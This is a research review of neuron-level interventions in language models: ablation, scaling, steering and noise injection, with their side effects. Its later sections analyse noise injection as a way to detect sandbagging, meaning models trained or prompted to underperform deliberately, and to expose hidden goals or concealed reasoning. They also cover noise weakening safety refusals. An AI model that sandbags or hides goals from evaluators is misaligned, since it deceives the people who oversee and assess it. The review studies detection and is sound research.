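If H-neurons cause false answers, zeroing them should produce fewer. Vaddi and Vaddi tested this in April 2026 on Qwen2.5-3B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with 200 questions in each of six domains. Zeroing the H-neurons raised the hallucination rate by 0.19 percentage points (p = 0.316), or about seven more wrong answers in 3,600. Tripling their activations lowered it by 0.06 points, and scaling random neurons barely changed it. A net change this small could mean that few answers changed or that improvements and new errors cancelled out.

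In September 2026, Cavus and colleagues reported a larger effect, but in the opposite direction from what was expected. They scaled nine neurons in Gemma 3 4B and seven in MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the model, and measured accuracy on 500 questions with five random seeds.

| Model and questions | Unchanged | H-neurons zeroed | H-neurons doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, general knowledge | 0.496 | 0.472 | 0.490 | 0.482 |
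| MedGemma 4B, biomedical | 0.486 | 0.477 | 0.467 | 0.504 |

Cavus and colleagues take this as confirmation that H-neurons have a causal effect beyond that of random neurons. The Gemma result supports this only weakly. Random neurons from the same layers account for 1.4 of the 2.4 percentage points lost, and the remaining percentage point equals five questions in 500. The reported significance test (p < 0.001) compares zeroing the H-neurons with leaving them unchanged, so it doesn't show that they matter more than random ones.

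Accuracy fell when Cavus and colleagues suppressed neurons that supposedly promote false answers, and also when they doubled the activations. General damage to the model could explain both results, and they acknowledge that they didn't test for it.

Steering experiments suggest the same conclusion. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) steered activations at a single layer in four models answering medical questions. Steering selected neurons shifted the output by 0.012 on their measure, compared with 0.008 for random neurons. The 95% confidence interval for the difference just included zero (−0.0002 to 0.0096), and targeted steering had no significant advantage in any of 16 combinations of model and dataset. Some combinations had fewer than 50 false answers to test, so those tests could easily have missed a small effect.

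One study did improve factual accuracy by zeroing neurons. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to list academic papers from memory. They used a related method to select a separate set of neurons for each part of a reference, then zeroed the neurons for one part at a time. The table shows the percentage of references in which that part was correct.

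| Part of the reference | Unchanged | Its selected neurons zeroed | Random neurons zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| title | 76.3% | 82.8% | 59.9% |
| authors | 17.5% | 23.7% | 15.3% |
| year | 48.5% | 46.5% | 40.8% |
| journal or conference | 41.2% | 35.1% | 35.2% |
| digital identifier (DOI) | 54.6% | 55.2% | 49.1% |

The gains for titles and authors are promising, but they amount to only six or seven more correct entries, since each condition covered about 100 references. Amplifying the DOI neurons fourfold also raised author accuracy to 23.7%, which suggests that changes of this size could be due to chance. Across the five parts, the advantage of selected neurons over random ones was not quite significant (p = 0.062).

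Amplifying the title neurons fourfold cut title accuracy to 4.7%, but it also cut author accuracy to zero and DOI accuracy to 2.4%. This looks more like general damage than specific control over title errors. The random control covered only zeroing, so it can't settle whether the damage from amplification is general.

### Why compliance and accuracy can disagree

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 50 right. Zeroing its H-neurons makes it decline six questions, five of which it would have got wrong. It now hallucinates less, giving 45 false answers instead of 50, but its accuracy falls from 50% to 49%.

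Cavus and colleagues counted explicit refusals as incorrect, so such an improvement might not show in their accuracy scores. Several of Vaddi and Vaddi's tasks required a choice between fixed options, which gives a model little opportunity to answer "I don't know". Vaddi and Vaddi point out that Gao and colleagues measured over-compliance, and suggest that the neurons' causal role may differ between behaviours.

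Much of the apparent disagreement could therefore come from measuring different things. A model can become less likely to accept a false premise without learning any new facts. To test the link with hallucination directly, researchers would need to count correct answers, false answers and refusals separately at each α.

The choice of measure may not explain everything, because the interventions also differed in strength. Cavus and colleagues zeroed nine neurons in Gemma 3 4B, whereas the share reported by Gao and colleagues would be about 35 neurons in that model. But zeroing more neurons wouldn't necessarily improve accuracy. Gao and colleagues conclude that simple suppression or amplification is not enough for effective control.

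### Are these the only neurons involved?

The L1 penalty can make a small set of neurons look more special than it is. Suppose two neurons always have the same contribution, and their weights must add up to 2. Weights of (2, 0) and (1, 1) give identical predictions and have the same L1 penalty, |2| + |0| = |1| + |1| = 2. Small chance variations in the data can therefore decide which neuron the classifier keeps. An L2 penalty, which adds up squared weights, is 4 for (2, 0) but 2 for (1, 1), so it spreads the weight over both neurons.

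Cavus and colleagues propose five checks for any claim that a behaviour depends on a small set of neurons. They compare sets using Jaccard similarity, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. These are their results for Gemma 3 4B on three sets of questions:

| Check | Warning sign | Result |
|---|---|---|
| correlation with unselected neurons | more than about 30% of selected neurons have a correlation above 0.7 | 19 of 22 neurons (86%) |
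| selection repeated on resampled data | average similarity below 0.7 | 0.45 to 0.69 |
| overlap with the neurons ranked highest under an L2 penalty | below 50% | 0% to 25% |
| scaling compared with random neurons in the same layers | no clear difference | 0.472 against 0.482 after zeroing |
| overlap between datasets or models | average similarity near zero | 0.29, 0.08 and 0 between datasets |

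The thresholds are rules of thumb, and the correlation result would be more informative with the same figure for random neurons as a comparison, since each selected neuron could correlate with any of almost 350,000 others. But the repeated selections and the L2 comparison also suggest that the method picks a few representatives from a larger group.

Vankadaru and colleagues found that a classifier using 500 random neurons from a suitable layer detected false medical answers almost as well as the best classifier (AUROCs of 0.763 to 0.859, compared with 0.767 to 0.863). Selecting neurons carefully helped mainly when the classifier used fewer than about 50. When Nguyen weakened the L1 penalty, the number of H-neurons in Gemma 3 4B rose from 38 to 219 and detection accuracy rose to 80.5%. The neuron that originally had the largest weight fell to fifth place, and removing it from the original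 classifier had lowered accuracy by only one percentage point.

The selection isn't arbitrary, though. In Gemma 3 4B, the sets for general knowledge and biomedical questions shared four neurons, far more than expected by chance, but no neuron appeared in all three datasets' sets. Nguyen's random controls also show that H-neurons affect compliance in a way that most neurons don't.

Zeroing H-neurons may have so little effect on accuracy because other neurons supply the same signal. As a stricter control, Cavus and colleagues suggest scaling unselected neurons that correlate closely with the H-neurons. If this changed compliance as much as scaling the H-neurons does, the effect would be shared by the larger group of correlated neurons.

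## What happens to abilities the perturbation was not aimed at?

Off-target effects have three main causes:

- Shared components: an attention head or MLP block may contribute to many tasks, so ablating it for one task removes its contribution to the others.
- Mixed-purpose neurons: a neuron may be active in several unrelated contexts, and a lasting perturbation changes it in all of them.
- Shifts that upset later layers: a large change can alter the normalisation or push the residual stream out of distribution, so that every later block receives unusual input.

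Suppose a neuron's activation averages 3 in insults and 2 in medical text, and each unit of activation adds 0.5 to the logit of a word for a body part. Halving the activation lowers that logit by 0.75 in insults and 0.5 in medical text. Zeroing it lowers the logit by 1.5 and 1, respectively. If later layers respond in proportion, the side effect is two-thirds of the intended effect at any scaling factor α. Changing α therefore can't make the perturbation more selective, but choosing a neuron that is less active in medical text can.

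A shift in activations that disrupts later layers usually harms many abilities at once, and the harm can appear suddenly as the perturbation grows. The collapse after zeroing a few critical neurons is an extreme case.

### Do neurons have one purpose or several?

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it seems to respond to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, which would force unrelated features to share neurons. If most neurons were polysemantic, almost any perturbation of a neuron would have side effects that are hard to predict.

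Two publications from late 2026 dispute this view. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative sides of a neuron's activation) in Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started rated only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and newer models.

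According to Cammarata, most neurons that seem mixed have grown from one concept into related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata calls the account a working hypothesis based on preliminary audits, and says the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations are counted and what counts as one job.

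*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) examines both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the output. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Their main example is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the word "John", both when the model is asked who wrote the fourth Gospel and when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program.

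Zeroing that neuron would weaken the answers to both questions. A neuron can have a single, easily described function and still serve unrelated topics, so changing even a clean neuron can affect abilities that weren't the target. Similarly, Cammarata's estimate can count a neuron as clean on both poles when each pole has a different function, but zeroing or scaling that neuron at every token affects both functions.

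The number of neurons involved is another difficulty. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) zeroed all but the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts of a mixture-of-experts model, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9% (*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Cammarata's companion paper). In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 models had to keep at each token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%. The share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

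In these results, the set of zeroed neurons can differ at every token. Zeroing a fixed set would probably do more harm, because a neuron that is idle at one token may be needed at the next. The reply shows that individually simple neurons can still work in very large groups, but it doesn't test the claim that 90% of poles have one main function.

### Heads and MLP blocks serve many tasks

Li and Subramani tested directly whether the parts of a model that matter for one task matter for others. They used two Gemma 2 models, two Llama 3.2 models and Qwen3-4B. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification (IOI, the name task), multiple-choice questions about a colour mentioned in the prompt, and an easy and a hard set of science questions. For each model and task, they followed these steps:

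1. Pair each of 1,000 examples with a slightly altered version that has a different answer.
2. Score every head and MLP block by its estimated effect on the answer, and keep the top 10% as that example's circuit. Do the same separately for neurons.
3. Define the task's circuit as the units that appear in at least half of the example circuits.
4. Set the circuit's activations to zero and measure accuracy on 200 new examples of each task.
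5. Compare the result with a matched random control, which zeroes the same number and kinds of units from outside the circuit.

Let D(A, B) be the accuracy that task A loses when the circuit for task B is ablated. The specificity gap for task A is then

gap(A) = D(A, A) − average of D(A, B) over the other five tasks

If addition loses 40 percentage points when its own circuit is ablated and an average of 38 when the other circuits are ablated, its gap is 2 points. The table gives the main results for two scoring methods, one based on integrated gradients and the other on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).

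| Measure | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| units in a model | 234 to 1,188 | 229,376 to 350,208 |
| median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit, integrated gradients | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| the same share, LRP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| average specificity gap, integrated gradients | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| average specificity gap, LRP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

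Ablating the circuits made of heads and blocks usually lowered accuracy more than the random control did. Their gap was so small because they mattered for almost every task.

The circuits also contained many of the same parts. With integrated gradients, circuits for different tasks had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.56, while circuits that the two scoring methods found for the same task had a similarity of only 0.23. The choice of method therefore changed a circuit more than the choice of task did. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of these heads mainly attended to the beginning-of-text token, as an attention sink does.

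Li and Subramani suggest that MLP blocks do general work that every task needs, such as retrieving knowledge or converting tokens into a useful form. They also point to superposition, since two tasks can rely on the same block while using different features in it. Reusing the same operations could help a model handle new tasks, so shared parts aren't necessarily a flaw.

A simpler explanation for part of the small gap may be that each circuit includes most of the model's MLP blocks. In Gemma 2 2B, the top 10% of components is about 23, and with integrated gradients over 90% of a circuit's components were MLP blocks, of which the model has only 26. Zeroing most of them would probably destroy almost any ability, so zeroing a task's own circuit could hardly do more damage than zeroing another task's circuit.

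The neuron circuits were much smaller. If 3.9% of an example's circuit belongs to the task's circuit, and each of those neurons appears in at least half of the examples, the task's circuit contains between 0.4% and 0.8% of the model's neurons. Some of the difference between 0.7 and 29.4 points could therefore come from how much of the model each ablation removed. Comparing heads, blocks and neurons at equal levels of overall damage would show whether the type of component also matters.

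Two tasks didn't follow the general pattern. Ablating the neuron circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) left accuracy on that task unchanged, perhaps because the model performs it mostly with attention heads or because self-repair hid the loss. The other exception was addition, in circuits of heads and blocks. Li and Subramani separated components shared by two tasks' circuits from those in only one, counting only components that appeared in every example. Ablating the components found only in the addition circuit removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For every other task, ablating the exclusive components reduced accuracy on other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more.

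Few of the neurons selected for one example of a task recur across other examples, which limits their use for control. For a typical task, about 96% of the neurons selected for one example were not in the task's circuit. Ablating the few that recurred still lowered accuracy on most tasks, but a set of neurons chosen this way only partly describes how the model performs the task. In Gemma 2 2B, sparse autoencoder features were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent across examples.

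### How far does the damage spread between abilities?

In August 2026, Han and colleagues tested a wider range of abilities, using 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. In one language task, the model has to follow "the key" or "the keys" with "is" or "are", and in a social one it has to name the emotion an event would cause. For each task, they selected the 0.1% of neurons most important for it, replaced those neurons' activations with values from an altered problem and tested the model on the other 45 tasks.

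| Domain of the selected neurons | Accuracy lost on other tasks in that domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| all task pairs | 25.9% | 2.5% |

Ablation did about ten times as much damage within a domain as across domains. Models with ablated language neurons made grammatical errors but still reasoned largely as before. When physical reasoning neurons were ablated, the models wrote grammatical text with wrong conclusions. Tasks from the same domain also shared 12.9% of their top neurons, compared with 3.0% for tasks from different domains.

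These results are encouraging for changing one broad ability while sparing the rest, but less so for narrower aims. The table excludes the task used to select the neurons, so the losses within a domain are also side effects. An attempt to remove one arithmetic skill would probably damage other mathematics, logic or programming skills too. Losses on particular pairs of tasks could also be larger than the averages suggest.

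In GPT-2, which couldn't do the reasoning tasks, language was separate from everything else, but the three kinds of reasoning were not separate from one another. Han and colleagues conclude that the finer divisions depend on a model's ability to solve the tasks. GPT-2 alone can't establish this, because it also differs from the other models in size and training.

Smaller groups of neurons can have much narrower functions. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a verb agreed with its subject. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) searched for such groups without choosing the behaviours in advance, by scoring the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B on 10 million prompts and grouping those that were often important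 together.

They then tested each group, or community, on new prompts. Zeroing a community had to change the next-token probabilities by a KL divergence of at least 0.7. Keeping it and zeroing the other neurons in the same layers could change them by at most 0.2. In both tests they changed activations only at the last token and left unchanged 17 neurons that were important on more than a fifth of all prompts.

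One community of six neurons makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Zeroing all six gave a median KL divergence of 4.99 on prompts ending in "an", while zeroing six random neurons usually changed little. When Shilov and colleagues kept these six and four of the spared neurons but zeroed the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, the divergence was only 0.053.

The community is highly redundant. With the rest of those layers zeroed, removing any one of the six neurons left the average divergence at 0.06 to 0.07, about the same as with all six. Removing the most important pair raised it to 0.65, and removing a third neuron raised it to 2.20. Other communities depend on a single neuron. In one that copies names from earlier text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Testing neurons one at a time would therefore miss the first community's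 function, although it would identify the second's.

The "an" community also seems very specific. Of the 20,339 prompts on which it passed the tests, 99.7% ended in "an". But Shilov and colleagues tested a community only on prompts where at least one of its neurons was among the most important, so they didn't measure how much zeroing it affects ordinary text.

Such small, reusable communities have also been found for only a minority of the model's predictions so far, and mostly for simple ones. A community of at most 128 neurons passed the tests in at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. Most communities handled common phrases or suppressed particular tokens, and only 3.7% were classified as retrieving information or computing. The search could have missed others, especially those that work across several tokens, so the true share could be higher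 than 10.3%.

### Neurons shared by helpfulness and harmlessness

Two aims can conflict if they use the same neurons in different ways. Tanwar and Atanasova studied this in 54 small reward models, which they trained to prefer helpful responses, harmless responses or both. For each aim, they selected the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation. About half of the selected neurons were the same for both aims, compared with 30% for random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer.

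They then zeroed different groups of these neurons in the models trained on both aims:

| Neurons zeroed | Change in accuracy on harmlessness tasks | Change in accuracy on helpfulness tasks |
|---|---|---|
| shared by both aims | −10.0 points | −4.4 points |
| selected for harmlessness only | −1.2 points | −0.8 points |
| selected for helpfulness only | 0.0 points | −0.8 points |

The shared neurons clearly mattered more, but they were also among the most active for both aims, so zeroing them may have done more general damage. Zeroing the neurons selected for only one aim had almost no specific effect on that aim.

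In another experiment, Tanwar and Atanasova replaced activations in models trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness with activations from models trained for only one. They scored the result +1 if the helpfulness and harmlessness activations changed a task's accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they changed it in opposite directions. On harmlessness tasks, the shared neurons averaged −0.50, compared with +0.38 for random neurons, which supports the idea that the two aims compete for the same neurons. On helpfulness tasks, the shared neurons averaged −0.04, so there was little sign of conflict.

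They also report that ablating the neurons for one aim often improved performance on the other. For example, zeroing the harmlessness neurons in a harmless model made it better at recognising when a model should answer. The table shows average accuracy on two sets of requests, one where the right response is to refuse and one where it is to answer.

| Model trained on | Task | Before zeroing | After zeroing |
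|---|---|---|---|
| harmlessness | should refuse | 98.7% | 71.2% |
| harmlessness | should answer | 5.8% | 32.8% |
| helpfulness | should refuse | 11.5% | 27.5% |
| helpfulness | should answer | 91.4% | 70.1% |

All four scores moved towards 50%, as they would if the models had simply become worse at telling responses apart. The apparent improvements are therefore weak evidence that the neurons for one aim suppress the other.

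### When perplexity ranks the damage wrongly

A general measure can miss off-target effects even when researchers look for them. AurA, for instance, raised perplexity on neutral text only slightly in most models, but people judged the resulting text less coherent. In a more extreme case, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) removed attention heads or neurons from GPT-2 small by setting their weights to zero (*Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*).

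They removed units either at random or in order of weight size, smallest first. They then tested the models on 300 sentences from the name task and measured perplexity on simple stories. A model that guessed between the two names would be right half the time.

| Units removed | Accuracy on the name task | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| none | 94.8% | 11.5 |
| 30% of heads, smallest weights | 51.4% | 23.4 |
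| 30% of heads, random | 36.4% | 140.1 |
| 30% of neurons, smallest weights | 17.7% | 74.6 |
| 30% of neurons, random | 35.6% | 102.1 |
| 50% of neurons, smallest weights | 33.7% | 262.3 |
| 70% of neurons, smallest weights | 42.2% | 18,934 |

Removing the 30% of neurons with the smallest weights made the wrong name more likely than the right one. On average, the right name's logit went from 2.9 above the wrong name's to 2.5 below it, which corresponds to odds of about 12 to 1 against the right name. Measured by perplexity, though, this model was less damaged than the one that had lost 30% of its heads at random. Removing more neurons raised perplexity enormously but moved accuracy on the name task back towards chance.

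All the heads that normally perform the task were still in place. Those that copy a name from the sentence still did so, but from the wrong position. One of them gave 65% of its attention to the wrong name and 5% to the right one. Checking only whether the heads were present would have missed this problem. Faumi and Sumanathilaka argue that the heads depend on information from the neurons to find the right name.

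Their explanation of why this method of choosing neurons did so much harm is less convincing, because they attribute the harm to the loss of the largest neurons but describe a procedure that removes those with the smallest weights. They also tested only one small model and did not retrain it after pruning.

A second task shows that the damage depends on which components an ability uses. GPT-2 relies mostly on MLP blocks to complete a sentence with a later year than the one it mentions. Removing the 30% of neurons with the smallest weights lowered accuracy on this task from 94.0% to 0.2%, while removing the 30% of attention heads with the smallest weights left it at 66.1%. A researcher therefore can't infer from one unaffected task that others are unaffected. Trained safety behaviour can also weaken when a perturbation is aimed at something else, so it needs its own tests.

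### Can side effects be forecast?

Testing every ability after every perturbation takes a lot of work. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) tried to predict side effects. They studied steering vectors rather than zeroing, scaling or noise, but their work is relevant because they measured many side effects of the same steering vectors.

The study covered 67 behaviours, such as being concise, showing initiative or admitting uncertainty, in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. Ong and colleagues had working steering vectors for 47 to 52 of these behaviours, depending on the model. They applied each vector at five strengths, within a range that kept the text coherent. Another language model then scored the responses for all 67 behaviours from 1 to 4.

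Steering one behaviour had a statistically significant side effect on another in 33% to 50% of the tested pairs, changing 22 to 33 other behaviours on average. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. A single trade-off between elaborate and terse responses accounted for about 64% of the variation in these effects.

Steering towards one trait often affected a second trait differently from how steering towards the second affected the first. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of traits with significant effects both ways, 18–26% had effects with opposite signs. The cosine similarity of two steering vectors is the same in either order, so it can't predict these differences. Even the best version of this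 measure explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

Ong and colleagues' forecast follows the change through the model:

forecast = (Wv) · r

Here v is the steering vector, W is a matrix that estimates how a change at the steered layer will appear a few layers later, and r is a direction in that later layer that indicates the other behaviour. Suppose v = (1, 0), W turns it into (0.5, −1), and r = (0, 1). The forecast is −1, so steering should reduce the other behaviour. Comparing v directly with r would predict no effect, because the two vectors are at right angles.

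They learned W and r from at most 2,039 ordinary responses per model. Measuring all the side effects directly had taken about 128,000 steered responses. Among the 10% of side effects predicted to be largest, the method got the direction right in 68–78% of cases, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common direction.

The method was worse at predicting the size of side effects. Picking the behaviours that usually change a lot, whatever the steering vector, identified the largest effects more accurately than the method did. When Ong and colleagues ranked all the side effects of a new vector, the forecasts correlated with the measured effects at only 0.35 to 0.39. Measurements from two separate sets of prompts correlated with each other at 0.83 to 0.91, so measurement error alone can't explain the poor forecasts.

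The same idea might work for neurons. Zeroing neuron i changes the residual stream by −nᵢvᵢ, so its output weights vᵢ could replace the steering vector. But the size of the change would depend on the text, and a fixed matrix would not predict sudden failures such as the loss of a massive activation. For now, the method is more useful for deciding which side effects to test first than for ruling any out.

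## What does random noise do to a model's behaviour?

Random noise can change some behaviours much more than others, even though it isn't aimed in any particular direction. Behaviours fail at different noise levels, so a moderate level may destroy one and leave another almost intact. Noise can therefore raise or lower a test score, or make a model refuse more or fewer requests.

### Noise in activations and noise in weights

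Suppose part of a model turns an input vector x into Wx, where W is a matrix of weights. Noise in the activations changes the output to

Wx + ε

where ε is a random vector, usually drawn afresh for each token. Noise in the weights changes it to

(W + E)x = Wx + Ex

where E is a random matrix that stays the same for the whole run.

The error Ex depends on the input x. If each entry of E has standard deviation σ, each entry of the error has standard deviation σ‖x‖, so doubling the input's length doubles the error. Tokens with similar inputs also get similar errors, whereas fresh activation noise gives each token an independent error. If an attention head averages 25 tokens equally, independent errors shrink to a fifth of their size, but identical errors don't shrink.

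Adding noise to the weights creates a slightly different model, which makes the same errors throughout a test. One random draw may improve a skill that another draw damages. Some experiments use a third kind of noise, adding the same random vector to the activations at every token, which amounts to steering in a random direction.

### Why noise can raise a test score

A model is sandbagging if it deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Suppose a model knows the answers to 90% of a set of four-option questions but deliberately gets only 30% right. If increasing noise disrupts the sandbagging before it disrupts the knowledge, the score rises and then falls.

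| Noise | Questions on which the model still sandbags | Accuracy on those questions | Accuracy on the rest | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 30% | – | 30% |
| light | 50% | 30% | 85% | 57.5% |
| moderate | 10% | 30% | 70% | 66% |
| heavy | 0% | – | 25% | 25% |

Without sandbagging, the same model would score 90%, 85%, 70% and 25%, so its accuracy would only fall.

Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, used this difference to detect sandbagging. They added Gaussian noise to the weights of models that they had prompted or fine-tuned to underperform. They raised σ from 0 to 0.01, used five random draws and calculated an improvement ratio:

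ξ = best accuracy with noise / accuracy without noise

In the example, ξ is 66/30 = 2.2 for the sandbagging model. Tice and colleagues found a ratio of 2.44 for Mistral-7B on AI2, a set of science questions, when the model was sandbagging, and 1.07 when it wasn't. For Mistral Large the ratios were 1.52 and 1.08. Tice and colleagues think noise disrupts whatever causes the underperformance while leaving the model's core abilities partly intact.

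Noise has to raise accuracy well above chance to reveal a hidden skill, so a high ratio isn't enough on its own. If a model avoids the right answers and scores 10% on four-option questions, noise that reduces it to guessing will raise its score to 25%, a ratio of 2.5. Most convincingly, noise restored Mistral Large's full performance in a setting where the model had underperformed without being told to.

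The ratio also favours models with low starting scores. A model that starts at 90% can't have a ratio above 1.11, while one that starts at 30% could reach 3.33.

Choosing the best of many runs also raises the ratio through luck. Suppose a normal model gets half of 1,000 questions right and the noise changes its answers only at random. The best of 20 independent runs would score about 53%, a ratio of 1.06. With only 100 questions, the best run would score about 59%, a ratio of 1.19. This may be why the ratios for normal models were slightly above 1.

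### A harder test of noise as a detector

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested noise injection on models designed to be hard to catch. One team trained a mix of sandbagging and harmless models, and another tried to tell them apart. Taylor and colleagues tried noise only after the game, when they already knew which models were sandbagging.

The two sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak, were fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Each did better on certain tests when the prompt contained a password, which showed that it was still able to do well on them. Cedar underperformed on many tests because it had learned to imitate a weaker model. Oak was meant to underperform mainly on a set of computer security challenges.

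Taylor and colleagues also added noise to the weights, but in a low-rank form. They multiplied two thin random matrices instead of drawing a separate number for every weight, so the noise depended on only a few directions in each layer's input. This version reproduced the earlier results for models prompted to sandbag, with a typical ratio of about 2.

The effect was much weaker in Cedar and Oak. The average ratio was 1.094 on tests where they sandbagged and 1.038 on tests where they performed well. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.018), but the reported spreads, 0.116 and 0.076, were both larger than the difference. If these are standard deviations of roughly normal distributions, a threshold halfway between the averages would miss about 40% of the sandbagging cases and wrongly flag about 36% of the others.

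The effect may be weaker because a prompted model has to apply the instruction to each question, while Cedar's training made imitating a weaker model its default behaviour. Taylor and colleagues suggest that such training may teach the model reflexes without a deeper understanding of the strategy. Noise might disrupt a multi-step strategy more easily than a reflex, but they didn't test this directly.

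#### Underperformance without intent

Noise also improved Oak's performance on two reasoning tests where the red team that trained it had not intended it to sandbag. On one of these, BIG-Bench Hard, Oak scored 80%, compared with 88% for the original Llama model. Fine-tuning Oak on a single correct example raised its score to 87%, so noise had revealed a real gap between what the model could do and what it normally did.

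Researchers call an ability under-elicited if a model has it but ordinary prompts don't bring it out. Taylor and colleagues found a correlation of 0.74 between the improvement ratio and how far each model's score had fallen below the original model's. The trend was similar with and without the password. They conclude that researchers can use noise to find where a model underperforms, but not to explain why.

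Part of this correlation may come from how the two measures are calculated. Both depend on the altered model's accuracy without noise, so a low baseline makes the fall in performance look larger and also raises the ratio. Suppose the original model scores 90% and two altered versions score 45% and 60%. If noise brings both to 63%, their ratios are 1.40 and 1.05, although they end up equally accurate. The similar results with and without the password are therefore better evidence that adding noise doesn't detect intent.

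Noise may still be useful for recovering an ability. Cedar's ratio reached 1.25 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Cedar's baseline elsewhere in the study was 37%, so a 25% increase would bring it to about 46%, close to the 45% it scored with the password. This comparison is approximate because the noise tests may have had a different baseline. The best run may also have been lucky.

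In these experiments, fine-tuning on one correct example restored performance more reliably than adding noise. It also sometimes improved harmless models, so it too makes it difficult to tell deliberate from accidental underperformance. Adding noise doesn't require a correct example, but it takes many runs with different noise levels and random draws, which uses a lot of compute on long tasks.

The evidence therefore supports a narrower version of the original claim. Noise in the weights can recover abilities that a model isn't showing, and the effect can be large when a prompt causes the underperformance. An improvement is a good reason to investigate the model further, but it doesn't show that the model was hiding anything, and a lack of improvement is only weak evidence that it wasn't.

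### Can activation noise reveal a secret?

Adding noise might also reveal secrets. If a model knows something but avoids saying it, noise might occasionally disrupt the avoidance without destroying the knowledge. Researchers call this technique fuzzing, after the practice of testing software with random inputs.

The results for activation noise are mixed. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, adding random vectors at the seventh of 28 layers made the model more likely to admit that it had followed a misleading hint in a mathematics question. It also answered correctly more often when the prompt told it to answer like a toddler who can't count. The effect was large when the model answered immediately but only moderate when it reasoned step by step. Vectors optimised to change the model's activations, a form of steering, revealed the hint more efficiently than random ones.

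Noise was much less useful for recovering mathematical reasoning that a model had learned to show only when given a password. On 32 problems, noise gave no improvement when the model always chose its most likely next token. With random sampling, the best of 100 noise vectors gave a small improvement, but with so many vectors and so few problems, this could easily be luck. Using noise to find good solutions for further training didn't help either.

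The main difference may be the length of the answer. Noise can produce a short admission by disrupting the model at one important moment, but to produce a long solution it must stop the concealment while leaving every step of the reasoning intact.

Noise also did little to expose a hidden goal in a model trained not to reveal it. At the most effective noise strength tested, about 0.7% of responses revealed the goal, compared with 0.1–0.2% without noise. For a 95% chance of seeing the goal at least once, an investigator would need about 430 independent responses at the 0.7% rate, or about 2,000 without noise, assuming a rate of 0.15%.

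This saving is useful if the investigator can recognise the true response, for example when a correct answer can be checked. It is less useful if the noisy model also invents goals, because the true goal would be hidden among them. The model's special training makes this a hard case, and another type of noise might have worked better. The experiment used one random vector for all tokens, so it provides little evidence about noise that changes from token to token.

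### Refusals and broken text

Noise can also disrupt behaviour that developers want to keep. Shahani and colleagues (2025) found in *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails* that activation noise raised the rate of harmful outputs by up to 27%, while step-by-step reasoning stayed largely intact.

Noise doesn't always make a model less cautious. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) examines models that run some of their layers repeatedly before choosing a token. At a moderate noise level, the Ouro Thinking models skipped their reasoning and gave a one-line refusal, so they refused more often. At a much higher level, some looped models stopped refusing, but their output was broken or off-topic rather than harmful.

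A fall in refusals can therefore mean either compliance or general collapse, so the study counts relevant answers, off-topic answers and broken text separately.

Broken text can also distort experiments that corrupt an input with noise and then restore some activations, like the one on landmarks in GPT-2 XL. Researchers calculate the share of the original result that returns as

recovery = (restored − corrupted) / (original − corrupted)

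Suppose the original score is 10, the corrupted score is 2 and the restored score is 6. Restoring the activations recovers 4 of the 8 points lost, or 50%. If the noise instead lowers the corrupted score to −6 and the restored score stays at 6, recovery rises to 12 of 16 points, or 75%, so the restored activations look more important only because the corrupted score is lower.

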